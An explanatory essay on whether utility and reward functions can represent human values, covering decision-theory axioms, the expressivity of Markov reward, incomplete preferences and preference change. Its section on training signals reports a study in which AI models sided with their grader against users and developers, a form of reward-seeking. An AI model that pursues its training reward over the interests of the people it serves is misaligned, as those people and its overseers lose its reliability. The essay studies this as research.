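# Can utility functions and reward functions capture human values?

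## What are utility and reward functions, and what is the complaint against them?

Utility functions and reward functions both represent what an agent wants as numbers. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, firm, animal or robot. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, uses utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, uses reward functions, which give a number for each step of experience. Training then pushes the machine towards behaviour with a large total. Researchers use both kinds of function to model people, and engineers use them to build AI systems meant to serve people.

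Critics think that utility and reward functions leave out part of a person's values, which are roughly what she cares about and would defend as worth caring about. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what these functions are, and the functions are often less than their names suggest.

### Utility

Decision theorists start from preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats as a subjective comparison in which an agent ranks X above Y. An agent who ranks them equally is indifferent. Economists once took utility to be an amount of pleasure, so that a person preferred X to Y because X gave her more of it. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that economists should use only the ranking. Frank Ramsey, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, later brought back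 numerical utilities, but as summaries of preferences rather than explanations of them.

Most choices have uncertain results, so von Neumann and Morgenstern considered agents who rank lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma gives the example of deciding whether to spend a year sailing the Caribbean. If the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, going is a lottery between a good year and a year of storm damage. Staying at home is also a lottery, with one certain outcome.

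The theorem rests on four conditions, or axioms, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with an apple, a banana and chocolate. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitivity means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. Independence means that if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted. Continuity means that if she prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, she finds some lottery between the apple and chocolate exactly as good as a banana for certain.

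Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if she has a utility function *u* whose expected value ranks lotteries just as she does. For a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise, that expected value is

*p* × *u*(A) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(C).

Continuity also provides a way to measure utilities. The best outcome under consideration gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. To measure the utility of an outcome B in between, we ask the agent what chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, would be exactly as good as B. If she answers 70%, B has a utility of 0.7, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Suppose B is staying at home, the best outcome is a year on a sound boat, and the worst is a year on a damaged one. A person who gives home 0.7 should not sail on a 50% chance of a sound boat, because that lottery is worth only 0.5 to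 her. Thoma's would-be sailor has utilities of 200 for the sound boat, 100 for home and 20 for the damaged boat, so sailing at the same odds has an expected utility of 110 and is better than staying home. On the scale from 0 to 1, her utility for home is about 0.44.

Neither scale is more correct than the other, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. That is why theorists call utility unique only up to scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. "Twice as good" therefore has no meaning. For Thoma's sailor, the sound boat has 2 times the utility of home on one scale and 2.25 times on the other. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities don't change, so home lies 44% of the way from the worst outcome to the best on both scales.

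Rational agents "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility, as Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory* puts it, whatever goes on in their heads. The theorem also doesn't tell anyone what to want, so a person who puts her neighbour's happiness above her own can have as good a utility function as a miser. Outcomes can include any detail that matters to the agent, such as who kept a promise or what happened the day before. This answers many quick counterexamples, but Thoma points out a problem with it. Suppose an agent prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. If she may count "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" as different outcomes, her preferences are no longer circular, and transitivity no longer constrains her at all. The philosopher John Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally prefer one to the other.

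### Reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in a loop. At each step the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, is the standard account. A Markov decision process formalizes the loop as a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that fixes the probability of each next state and reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the current state has to include anything in the past that matters for the future.

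One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search, wait for someone to bring a can or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Each can earns 1, and a flat battery, after which somebody has to rescue the robot, costs 3. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, a sum of future rewards in which a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less:

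*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

Let γ be 0.9. Suppose the robot finds two cans in the first step, leaving its battery low. In the second step it searches again and the battery goes flat. In the third, after its rescue, it finds two more cans. Its return over the three steps is 2 + 0.9 × (−3) + 0.81 × 2 = 0.92. If it had recharged in the second step, for a reward of 0, its return would have been 2 + 0 + 1.62 = 3.62.

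The robot cannot know its future rewards, so it learns a value function, which estimates the return to expect from each state, given a way of behaving. A state's value can differ from the reward received there. In a small grid world from the same chapter, an agent that moves at random gets 10 points whenever it leaves a certain square, but the value of that square is only 8.8, because the agent lands near the edge of the grid, where it loses points for collisions. Another square gives 5 points and has a value of 5.3. The term "value function" can mislead in a discussion of human values, because the function predicts reward, which need not be anything people care about.

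Sutton's reward hypothesis extends this engineering device into a general claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan count it among the dogmas of their own field in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

The idea of reward descends from that of utility, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training AI systems with people's judgements, traces this ancestry from a logic manual of 1662 to the control theory of 1960. Bowling and colleagues show how to convert a utility function over whole histories into a reward function, by making the reward for each step the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. Such a reward may depend on the entire history, and it is harder to say when a reward that depends only on the latest step could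 replace it. Like utilities, reward numbers mean little in isolation. Abel and Ho argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it stands for. Unlike with utilities, however, adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best. A robot that receives −1 for every step until it escapes from a maze has a reason to hurry, and adding 1 to every reward removes that reason.

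### Three jobs for one function

People give these functions at least three different jobs, and many disputes come from running them together.

A function can describe an agent's choices. Leonard Savage, who extended the theorem to cases where no probabilities are given, presented utility as a convenient summary of preferences. A function can also be what in fact motivates the agent. Those whom Thoma calls realists think of utility as a real strength of desire. And a function can be a training signal, a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the agent after it has acted.

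People do not calculate utilities before they buy lunch, which is evidence against utility as a conscious motive but not against utility as a description of their choices. A proof that every coherent chooser has a utility function does not show that she measures her options on an internal scale. It gives even less reason to think that a machine trained on that function would acquire her values.

AI researchers disagree about whether a training signal becomes a motive. Sutton and Barto describe reward as something the agent seeks. Alex Turner rejects this view for trained neural networks in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that when a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to the act, and those were mostly about rubbish. The robot need not come to want reward, just as evolution selected animals for genetic fitness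 without making them aim at it. Turner accepts that a system could come to pursue reward but does not expect reward to be its main motive.

Newer evidence makes that expectation look too confident. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used invented documents to make models believe that their grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, then tested which side the models took. Snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training often sided with the grader, and did so more as training went on. So a training signal can become a motive, at least in part, though when this happens is still an empirical question. High scores in training can't settle it, because, as Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a system that wants reward, a system with habits that reward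 has shaped, and a system with some quite different long-term goal could all behave in ways that training favours.

The two jobs may be separate in people as well. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that the brain's reward signals inform an estimate of what a person is after, as signals from the retina inform an estimate of distance, but are not themselves what the person is after. On this view, someone who wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories has corrected the estimate without a new reward signal.

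### Four charges

The complaint that such functions cannot capture human values contains four separate charges, and one can accept some of them without the others.

The first complaint is that the functions put everything on a single scale. Completeness requires every pair of options to be ranked, with ties allowed, and critics say some pairs can't be. To use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. She need not be indifferent, because if she were, a small bonus on either side would settle the choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about people. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) extends it to living things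 in general. Hamidi and Deacon think bodily needs are limits to respect and don't add up to a total to maximise. They grant that a function can weigh many things against one another, so the complaint has to be that for some things no weighting is correct.

Critics also say the functions are static. A reinforcement learner can change what it knows, how it acts and what it predicts, but its reward function stays fixed as the standard for judging whether those changes are improvements. Standard decision theory takes an agent's preferences as given and doesn't explain how they arose. But in people, the standard itself seems to change. A man who never wanted children has a daughter and comes to care about her more than the career he used to put first. It would be odd to say he had found a better route to his old ends. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that attempts to fit AI to a person's reward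 function assume preferences that are "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial", and that it is unclear what a good fit would be once the preferences change. The defender's best reply is that the father may only have learned a fact about what having a daughter is like, and that he always cared about whatever she turned out to bring.

One charge against these functions is that they come from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto always treat reward as external to the agent, because it defines the task, but by "external" they mean that the agent cannot change it at will. In their usage an animal's muscles are external to it too, and its rewards presumably arise inside its body. The charge must therefore be about authorship, meaning that somebody else decided what the agent is to pursue. Hamidi and Deacon observe that in AI this somebody is the engineer. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*,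 discusses a kitchen robot that David Silver and colleagues had used to argue that a single reward for cleanliness would give rise to perception, memory, language and social intelligence. Glukhov replies that the robot might do best by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. Its designer has to add prohibitions, and check them again when the family gets a new pet, so the good judgment still comes from the designer. Enactive critics, who tie mind to life, go further and hold that only a body that maintains itself can have values. The charge applies less to utility functions than to reward functions, because their numbers come from the agent's own preferences, at least until an engineer writes one for a machine.

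The remaining charge is that both formalisms leave out intention, a settled commitment to a plan that guides later reasoning and resists reconsideration. Suppose two jobs in different cities tie in someone's ranking. Once she has decided on the one in Leeds, she stops comparing them and looks for a flat there, and she would think it silly to reopen the question for a minor reason. Her ranking of the jobs need not have changed. The philosopher Michael Bratman made the best-known case that intention is more than a combination of beliefs and desires. Among the critics of reward, Glukhov comes closest to this charge, claiming that entrepreneurs deliberately commit to suboptimal courses of action and that reward maximisation cannot explain this. He asserts this more than he shows it, since a commitment that reduces reward this year may still bring the largest total over a lifetime. But the charge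 requires only that two people with the same beliefs and utilities can think and act differently because one of them has made up her mind, whether or not her commitment reduces her reward.

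## Which goals can a single reward signal express?

Even if a person's values never changed, one could still object that a single scale cannot represent them all. The boldest case for a single reward comes from "Reward is enough" (2021), in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that intelligence, with all its abilities, serves the maximisation of reward. Besides a kitchen robot, they imagined an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn how tides move pebbles, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation.

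Even if they are right that reward is enough to produce intelligence, it might not be enough to express what people care about. An agent could become brilliant at gathering pebbles and care about nothing else. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) compare such an agent to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that is given the task of making paperclips, enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. The rest of this section discusses Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which is about whether reward can express goals.

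### One number or several

Silver and colleagues think that a single number can represent many concerns, because a reward can be a weighted combination of them. Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums can never favour certain compromises. Suppose a robot looks after two patients. If it spends all day with one, that patient gets 10 units of benefit and the other gets none. If it divides its time, each gets only 4, because it loses hours walking between wards. A fair-minded nurse might well divide the day, but no weighting favours doing so. If the first patient's benefit has a weight of *w* and the second's has a weight of 1 − *w*, dividing the day scores 4 whatever *w* is. Staying with one patient scores 10*w* or 10(1 − *w*), and the larger of these is always at least 5.

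A single number can still favour the divided day if it measures something else, such as the benefit to whichever patient has had less. The divided day then scores 4 and the other two plans score 0. But the robot can no longer reach this score by adding up a fixed reward for each hour. An hour with the first patient raises the score if she is behind and adds nothing if she is ahead, so the reward for that hour depends on how the day has gone so far. The example therefore doesn't rule out using a single number, but it does show a problem with adding up rewards that ignore the past.

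Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. A region at the front of the brain may value food, drink and other goods on a common scale, but the weights shift, so that food counts for more when the animal is hungry. This doesn't seem to be a problem for a single reward, because a designer can make hunger part of the state and let the reward for food depend on it. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge this, even though they reject the reward hypothesis. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger, practical argument for keeping separate scores, which holds whether or not a single score could express the goal. An agent that keeps separate scores can adapt at once when its owner wants a different trade-off, and it can show an overseer which trade-off it made.

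### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) formalised the question in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Alice has a task in mind and must convey it to Bob, a learner who maximises reward, through a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Her task can take three forms. She may divide Bob's possible policies (rules that pick an action in every state) into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She may rank policies from better to worse, possibly leaving some pairs unranked. Or she may rank courses of events, for example preferring those in which Bob safely reaches a goal within thirty steps, or at least a halfway point within twenty. A reward function captures the task if the total rewards it yields agree with Alice's division or ranking.

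For each form, Abel and colleagues proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward does this. Their main example has two states and two actions, and it works just as well with meals. Bob eats lunch and dinner every day, whatever he does, and each time he chooses pizza or salad. Alice wants him to eat something different at each meal. Two plans are acceptable, pizza then salad and salad then pizza. The other two, pizza twice and salad twice, are not. Write *L* for the rewards at lunch and *D* for those at dinner. The two acceptable plans together earn

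[*L*(pizza) + *D*(salad)] + [*L*(salad) + *D*(pizza)],

and the two unacceptable plans together earn

[*L*(pizza) + *D*(pizza)] + [*L*(salad) + *D*(salad)].

Both lines contain the same four numbers, so their totals are equal. But if each acceptable plan had a higher total than each unacceptable one, the first line would be larger. If Alice instead makes both acceptable plans optimal, with a total of *V* each, the unacceptable plans also add up to 2*V*. Neither can exceed *V*, so both are optimal too. Discounting dinner doesn't help, because it shrinks the same two numbers in both lines.

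A Markov reward also cannot express the goal that a robot on a grid should always move in one direction, no matter which. In each square, the reward would have to favour the direction the robot took before, but a Markov reward cannot depend on earlier moves.

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each variation. In nearly every variation, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results don't give a failure rate for human values, because people don't pick their goals at random. For all three forms of task, Alice can use an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But she has to know which environment Bob will be in, because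 a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both.

The original theorem establishes only that some finite environments contain an inexpressible task of the first form. Abel and Ho overstated it in their informal restatement in 2026, where they extended the claim to every finite environment. An environment with one state and two actions is a counterexample, because Alice can always express her wishes by giving the higher reward to the action she accepts, or equal rewards if she accepts both.

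In another of the 2021 counterexamples, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he can never reach. A reward function can't express this preference, because two policies that differ only in an unreachable state earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, since the two policies lead to the same events. That seems reasonable for designing robots, but it is less obviously right for people, who can care whether a friend would have betrayed them even if the occasion never arose.

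### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues found the exact condition under which a Markov reward exists. They begin with preferences over histories and lotteries over histories. The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern are enough to guarantee a reward that may depend on the entire past. A reward that depends only on the latest step also requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

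Let *t* be a single step and let *A* and *B* be two possible futures. Write *t*·*A* for the history in which *t* comes first and *A* follows. The axiom requires that putting *t* in front of both futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on *t* alone:

*u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)].

Under this axiom, a first step may reduce how much the difference between two futures matters, but it may not reverse a preference between them or create one where there was none. When γ(*t*) is 1, the axiom is a kind of indifference about delay. For example, if a coin flip will give someone either a wonderful week or a dreary one, and she has to put a dentist's appointment before one of them, she doesn't care which.

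Now let *B* be the empty history, in which nothing happens and whose utility is 0. Write *r*(*t*) for the utility of the step *t* by itself, and *h* for any history that follows. The axiom becomes

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*).

The utility of a history is thus the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. This is the standard return in reinforcement learning, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward of this kind represents them. They have since added a version of the proof in the proof checker Lean.

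Suppose a diner values a pizza alone and a salad alone at 2 each, a pizza followed by another pizza at 3, and a pizza followed by a salad at 4. The reward for a pizza must be 2. The two pizzas then give 3 = 2 + γ(pizza) × 2, so γ(pizza) is 0.5, but the pizza and the salad give 4 = 2 + γ(pizza) × 2, so γ(pizza) is 1. It can't be both, so no reward on meals alone fits her preferences. They violate the axiom because a pizza and a salad are equally good as futures and should remain so after a pizza, but she values a pizza followed by a salad 1 more than two pizzas.

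Adding the last meal to the state fixes this. Without any discount, a meal now earns 2 if it is the first or differs from the last one, and 1 if it repeats it. Two pizzas earn 2 + 1 = 3, and a pizza and a salad earn 2 + 2 = 4. Alice can do the same for Bob by having the state at dinner record what he had for lunch. For the robot with two patients, the state has to record how much benefit each has had.

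How far this repair supports the critics is debatable. A defender can say that the diner's goal did have a reward function, once somebody described her situation properly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that most of the difficulty lies in describing the situation. They argue that unless designers choose carefully what the state includes, a reward function can't easily express a wish to keep a promise or to live a life that makes sense as a story. For promises, the state would have to include what someone promised and to whom, and perhaps whether the other person has since released her from the promise.

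Keeping track of the past also takes many states. With two dishes to choose from, a record of the last ten meals takes 1,024 states, and a record of the last thirty takes more than a billion. A machine that learns by returning to the same state many times will rarely return to any of them. But these are difficulties of bookkeeping and computation, and they don't show that reward can't express a value that depends on the past.

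### Goals that break the older axioms

Adding memory cannot help when a goal violates one of the first four axioms, because even a utility function over whole histories cannot represent such a goal. Independence is the easiest of these axioms to violate. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. For example, the owner of a driverless taxi might want the highest earnings that an average energy budget allows. The fast route earns 10 and uses one unit of energy more than the budget. The slow route earns 4 and uses one unit less than the budget. Parking earns nothing and also uses one unit less than the budget.

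The owner prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the budget. If a coin flip decides whether the taxi drives or parks, the fast route earns 5 on average and exactly meets the budget, while the slow route earns 2. The owner now prefers the fast route, although the only change was to mix both routes with the same alternative, parking, in the same proportion. This reversal violates independence, so no reward maximised in expectation can produce it.

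Hamidi and Deacon think that bodily limits, such as those on a cell's temperature, acidity and salt, have this form. But the reversal in the taxi case came from stating the limit as an average. A body that is far too hot half the time and far too cold the other half meets its limit on average and still dies. If a limit applies to each course of events separately, a utility function can usually respect it by assigning death a very low utility.

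The exception is a concern that takes absolute priority over others. Vamplew and colleagues mention lexicographic orderings, in which the first concern decides and the second only breaks ties. Suppose the taxi's owner puts passengers' lives above punctuality in this sense. She prefers a safe, early arrival to a safe arrival on time, and prefers both to a fatal crash. Continuity requires some gamble between arriving early and crashing that she finds exactly as good as arriving on time. No such gamble exists, because any chance of a crash, however small, makes the gamble worse than arriving on time, and with no chance of a crash it is better. No utility function can therefore represent her preferences. People often describe their values like this, but even those who call life priceless accept a small risk of death when they drive to the cinema. A few prohibitions may be different, if someone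 would not accept even the slightest risk of breaking them for any gain.

*Three Dogmas*, by Abel and colleagues, also cites the paradox of the economist Maurice Allais as a difficulty. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Give nothing a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1, and $1 million a utility of *x*. The first choice requires *x* > 0.89*x* + 0.10, or 0.11*x* > 0.10. The second requires 0.11*x* < 0.10, so no value of *x* fits both choices.

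This pattern is less damaging than it looks. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goals from her behaviour in pursuing them, which may contain mistakes. She might also feel much worse about winning nothing if she had turned down a guaranteed million. If it is rational to mind this, then "nothing, after turning down a million" is a separate outcome by Broome's standard, and a utility function that includes it can fit both choices.

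Circular preferences arise easily in groups, though hardly anyone defends them in a single person. This can affect reward models, which predict which of several answers people would prefer, because developers commonly train them on the pooled judgements of many people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three answers, in which two thirds of the judgements favour the first over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. Three people with consistent preferences can produce this if one ranks the answers 1, 2, 3, another 2, 3, 1, and another 3, 1, 2. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to give the first answer a higher score than itself, which is impossible. Describing the answers in more detail doesn't help, because it can expose a circle that a cruder description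 hid by failing to tell some of them apart.

### Options that a person cannot rank

Critics attack the completeness axiom most often, usually with cases like that of the pyramids and the panda. In an example that Johan Gustafsson discusses in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), someone compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra £1,000 a year for the lawyer would make her prefer law, but it doesn't. She prefers law with the £1,000 to law without it, and still can't rank either against the clarinet, so her preferences are incomplete.

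Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a graver case, a choice between staying in a democracy, with a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Likewise, a walk on the beach and a breakfast may be comparable for some purpose even if no single unit measures the value of both.

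One response is to define preference as choice. Completeness is then nearly trivial, because a person who has to pick a career will pick one. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) contrasts this with preference as a state of mind, which is naturally incomplete. The second sense is the relevant one, since the complaint about values concerns what people care about. Gustafsson mentions a subtler response, on which the clarinettist's preferences are indeterminate. There is then no fact about which career she prefers, though each way of settling the matter would give her a complete ranking. Even so, a single utility function would be more precise than her values are.

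Defenders of completeness have a stronger argument, the money pump. As Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), such an argument tries to show that an otherwise rational person who violates some requirement could end up paying for something she might have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices were coming. Suppose the woman has an offer from a law firm that includes the extra £1,000, and she is allowed to swap it for a place in an orchestra. She doesn't prefer the law job, so she may accept. She is then allowed to swap the orchestra place for the same law job without the £1,000. She doesn't prefer the orchestra to that either, so she may accept again, which would leave her with a job she considers worse than the one she started with.

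The money pump against incomplete preferences is weaker than the one against circular preferences. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a reason to make every trade, while the woman with a gap in her preferences merely has no reason to refuse. Elliott Thornley uses this difference in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). AI researchers had often cited theorems as showing that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when a better one is available. Thornley went through the theorems and found that none of them states this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, assumes that preferences are complete.

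Thornley also suggests that the woman can avoid the pump by adopting a rule never to choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. When she took the orchestra job, she turned down the law job with the £1,000. She likes the law job without the money less than that, so she refuses to swap the orchestra job for it. The rule never makes her act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the law job to the orchestra job.

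One objection is that the past should not matter, because the better law job is no longer on offer and the woman now has the same two options as someone who was never offered it. But people often let their past choices decide when their preferences don't, and it isn't clear what is irrational about doing so when the alternative is to lose £1,000. The rule does require a memory of rejected offers, much as the diner's reward required a memory of the last meal.

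The other objection is that a woman who follows the rule will look from the outside like someone with complete preferences who values the orchestra at least as much as the better law job. This is true within one series of trades, but not necessarily across several. Suppose she declines the orchestra when she starts with the plain law job, and declines law with an extra £1,000 when she starts with the orchestra. A utility function would have to rank plain law at least as high as the orchestra, and the orchestra at least as high as the better law job. But she would happily take the extra £1,000 if she could get it without changing careers. No single utility function fits all of these choices, even though she doesn't lose any money by making them.

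So the money pump doesn't show that gaps are irrational, but *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that they create another problem. Imagine that the woman judges careers by security and by artistic worth, and prefers one option to another only if it does better on both. Law scores 10 and 0, the clarinet 0 and 10, and teaching music 4 and 4. She can't rank teaching against either of the others. But a coin flip between law and the clarinet averages 5 on both standards, so she prefers the flip to teaching, even though either result would give her a career that she doesn't prefer to teaching. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that a gamble should not be better than a certain outcome unless at least one of its possible results is. If preferences have gaps over a rich enough set of options, Negative Dominance and Independence can't both hold, so critics of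 completeness have to give up one of these two attractive principles.

I­t seems to me a price that one can pay.

The reward function of a machine that serves her has to assign a number to each career. If the numbers are the same, the machine will treat an extra £1,000 as enough to decide her career. If they differ, the machine will steer her towards one career based on a preference she doesn't have.

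### Other languages for goals

The researchers who proved these results have not abandoned reward. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues want their field to drop two other habits entirely, concentrating on environments at the expense of agents and assuming that learning ends when the agent has found a solution. They criticize the reward hypothesis less strongly and doubt that it should be called a dogma. They advise understanding what the five axioms require before writing a reward function, and being open to other ways of describing goals.

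Abel and Ho argue that if rewards are a notation for preferences, different notations can have the same meaning, as "eat out less" and "cook at home more" nearly do, and some can express more than others. They list several that go beyond Markov reward, including constraints, lexicographic goals and temporal logic, which has symbols for relations in time such as "always" and "until". Markov reward is popular in large part because it suits dynamic programming, a method that computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Even a modest change, such as maximising the average reward over an endless future, makes the computation harder.

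They suspect that any account of goals that concerns experience will translate into some preference relation. But a preference relation can have gaps, so even if they are right, the woman with the clarinet could have goals that translate into preferences but not into any reward.

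## Do people's values change, or only their beliefs and circumstances?

Everybody's preferences change all the time as they learn new information. Someone who doesn't care which of two lottery tickets she gets will want the left one as soon as she hears that it has won. She wanted to win all along, and has only learned which ticket won. A fixed utility function can describe this, because her utilities for winning and losing stay the same and only the probabilities change. The objection that utility functions are static has force only if people also change how much they value the outcomes themselves.

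### What would count as a change in values

The lottery example comes from Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023), which calls the preference for the left ticket derived because a preference for winning and a belief about the ticket together explain and justify it. A preference is fundamental if no other preference explains and justifies it in this way. Two people can want the same things but differ in which of their preferences are fundamental. For example, one believer fundamentally wants to do good and obeys God because she thinks that God commands the good, while another fundamentally wants to obey God and does good because God commands it. They might behave alike all their lives unless they came to believe that God had commanded something cruel.

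To tell whether a change in preference is merely derived, we have to ask whether what the person learned gives her a reason, in light of her other preferences, for the new one. New information can cause a change without giving such a reason. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a sociable man who learns from a letter that someone he loves has died, and loses his taste for company. The letter caused the change, but it contained nothing about parties that would make them a worse way to get what he already wanted.

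In principle, we could test whether someone's values have changed by giving them the same facts and options at two times and seeing whether they rank the options differently. For the father who came to care more about his daughter than his career, this would mean telling him beforehand exactly what life with her would be like. If he would still have put his career first, his fundamental preferences have changed since. Nobody can run this experiment, because he can only learn what life with her is like by living with her.

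A weaker sign that someone's values have changed is that the cause didn't work by giving them reasons. Heroin, sleep deprivation and brain damage interfere with the neural system on which preferences depend, and growing up and pregnancy may well affect it too. Strohmaier and Messerli think it would be surprising if fundamental preferences always survived such effects unchanged. Some economists maintain that tastes never change, but it is hard to explain the changes of puberty as the result of learning new facts.

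Such cases make it likely that fundamental preferences sometimes change, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary adult life, or whether the preferences that change include any that people would call their values. Answering those questions requires measurements, and measurements taken at different times can differ simply because the person was tired, the question was worded differently, or she had no settled preference to report.

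### Wants of the moment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort preferences into layers ranging from immediate wants to abstract values, with practical goals and a person's sense of who she is in between. Immediate wants change fastest. Hunger and arousal, for example, alter how patient people are and what risks they will take. But someone who wants lunch at noon and not at two hasn't changed her values, and a fixed function can account for her hunger.

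People's rankings can also change simply because time passes. Suppose a man would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30, but would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow. When the thirtieth day comes, he will reverse his ranking of the same two payments without having learned anything. Many people are impatient in this way. A constant discount rate can't produce this reversal, because it reduces a payment's value by the same proportion for each day of delay. But a fixed rule that gives extra weight to immediate payments can, so his ranking may change even though the disposition behind it doesn't.

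Other reversals happen without any time passing. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Kanwal and Tran mention a similar result from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people liked a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, although the odds were identical.

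Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often have no existing ranking of their options and construct one when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. If that is right, the bets show that a person may have had no definite preference until she had to answer, not that her preference changed. The woman who can't rank law against the clarinet may also have no definite preference, even though that choice matters far more to her. If people construct preferences this way, a researcher who measures them twice may also find a difference that the questions helped to cause.

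### Does choosing change what people like?

If a question can create a preference, perhaps a choice can too. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The second time, they rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something good, which people relieve by deciding it wasn't so good. Researchers later reported the effect for music, jobs and political candidates, and in four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys.

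Chen and Risen then pointed out, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), that Brehm's design would produce this result even if nobody's liking changed. Suppose a woman's real liking for two albums is 6.5 and 7.5 out of 10, but she happens to rate both at 7. Offered one of them, she will probably take the album she really likes more. If she does, her later ratings will average 7.5 for the album she chose and 6.5 for the one she rejected. The choice appears to have changed how much she likes them, but it only revealed a difference that her first ratings didn't show.

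Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the free-choice experiment 10,000 times with participants whose preferences never changed. Chosen items still rose and rejected items still fell, as dissonance theory predicts. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof, which the simulation doesn't depend on, is incorrect as it stands, though part of it can be saved.

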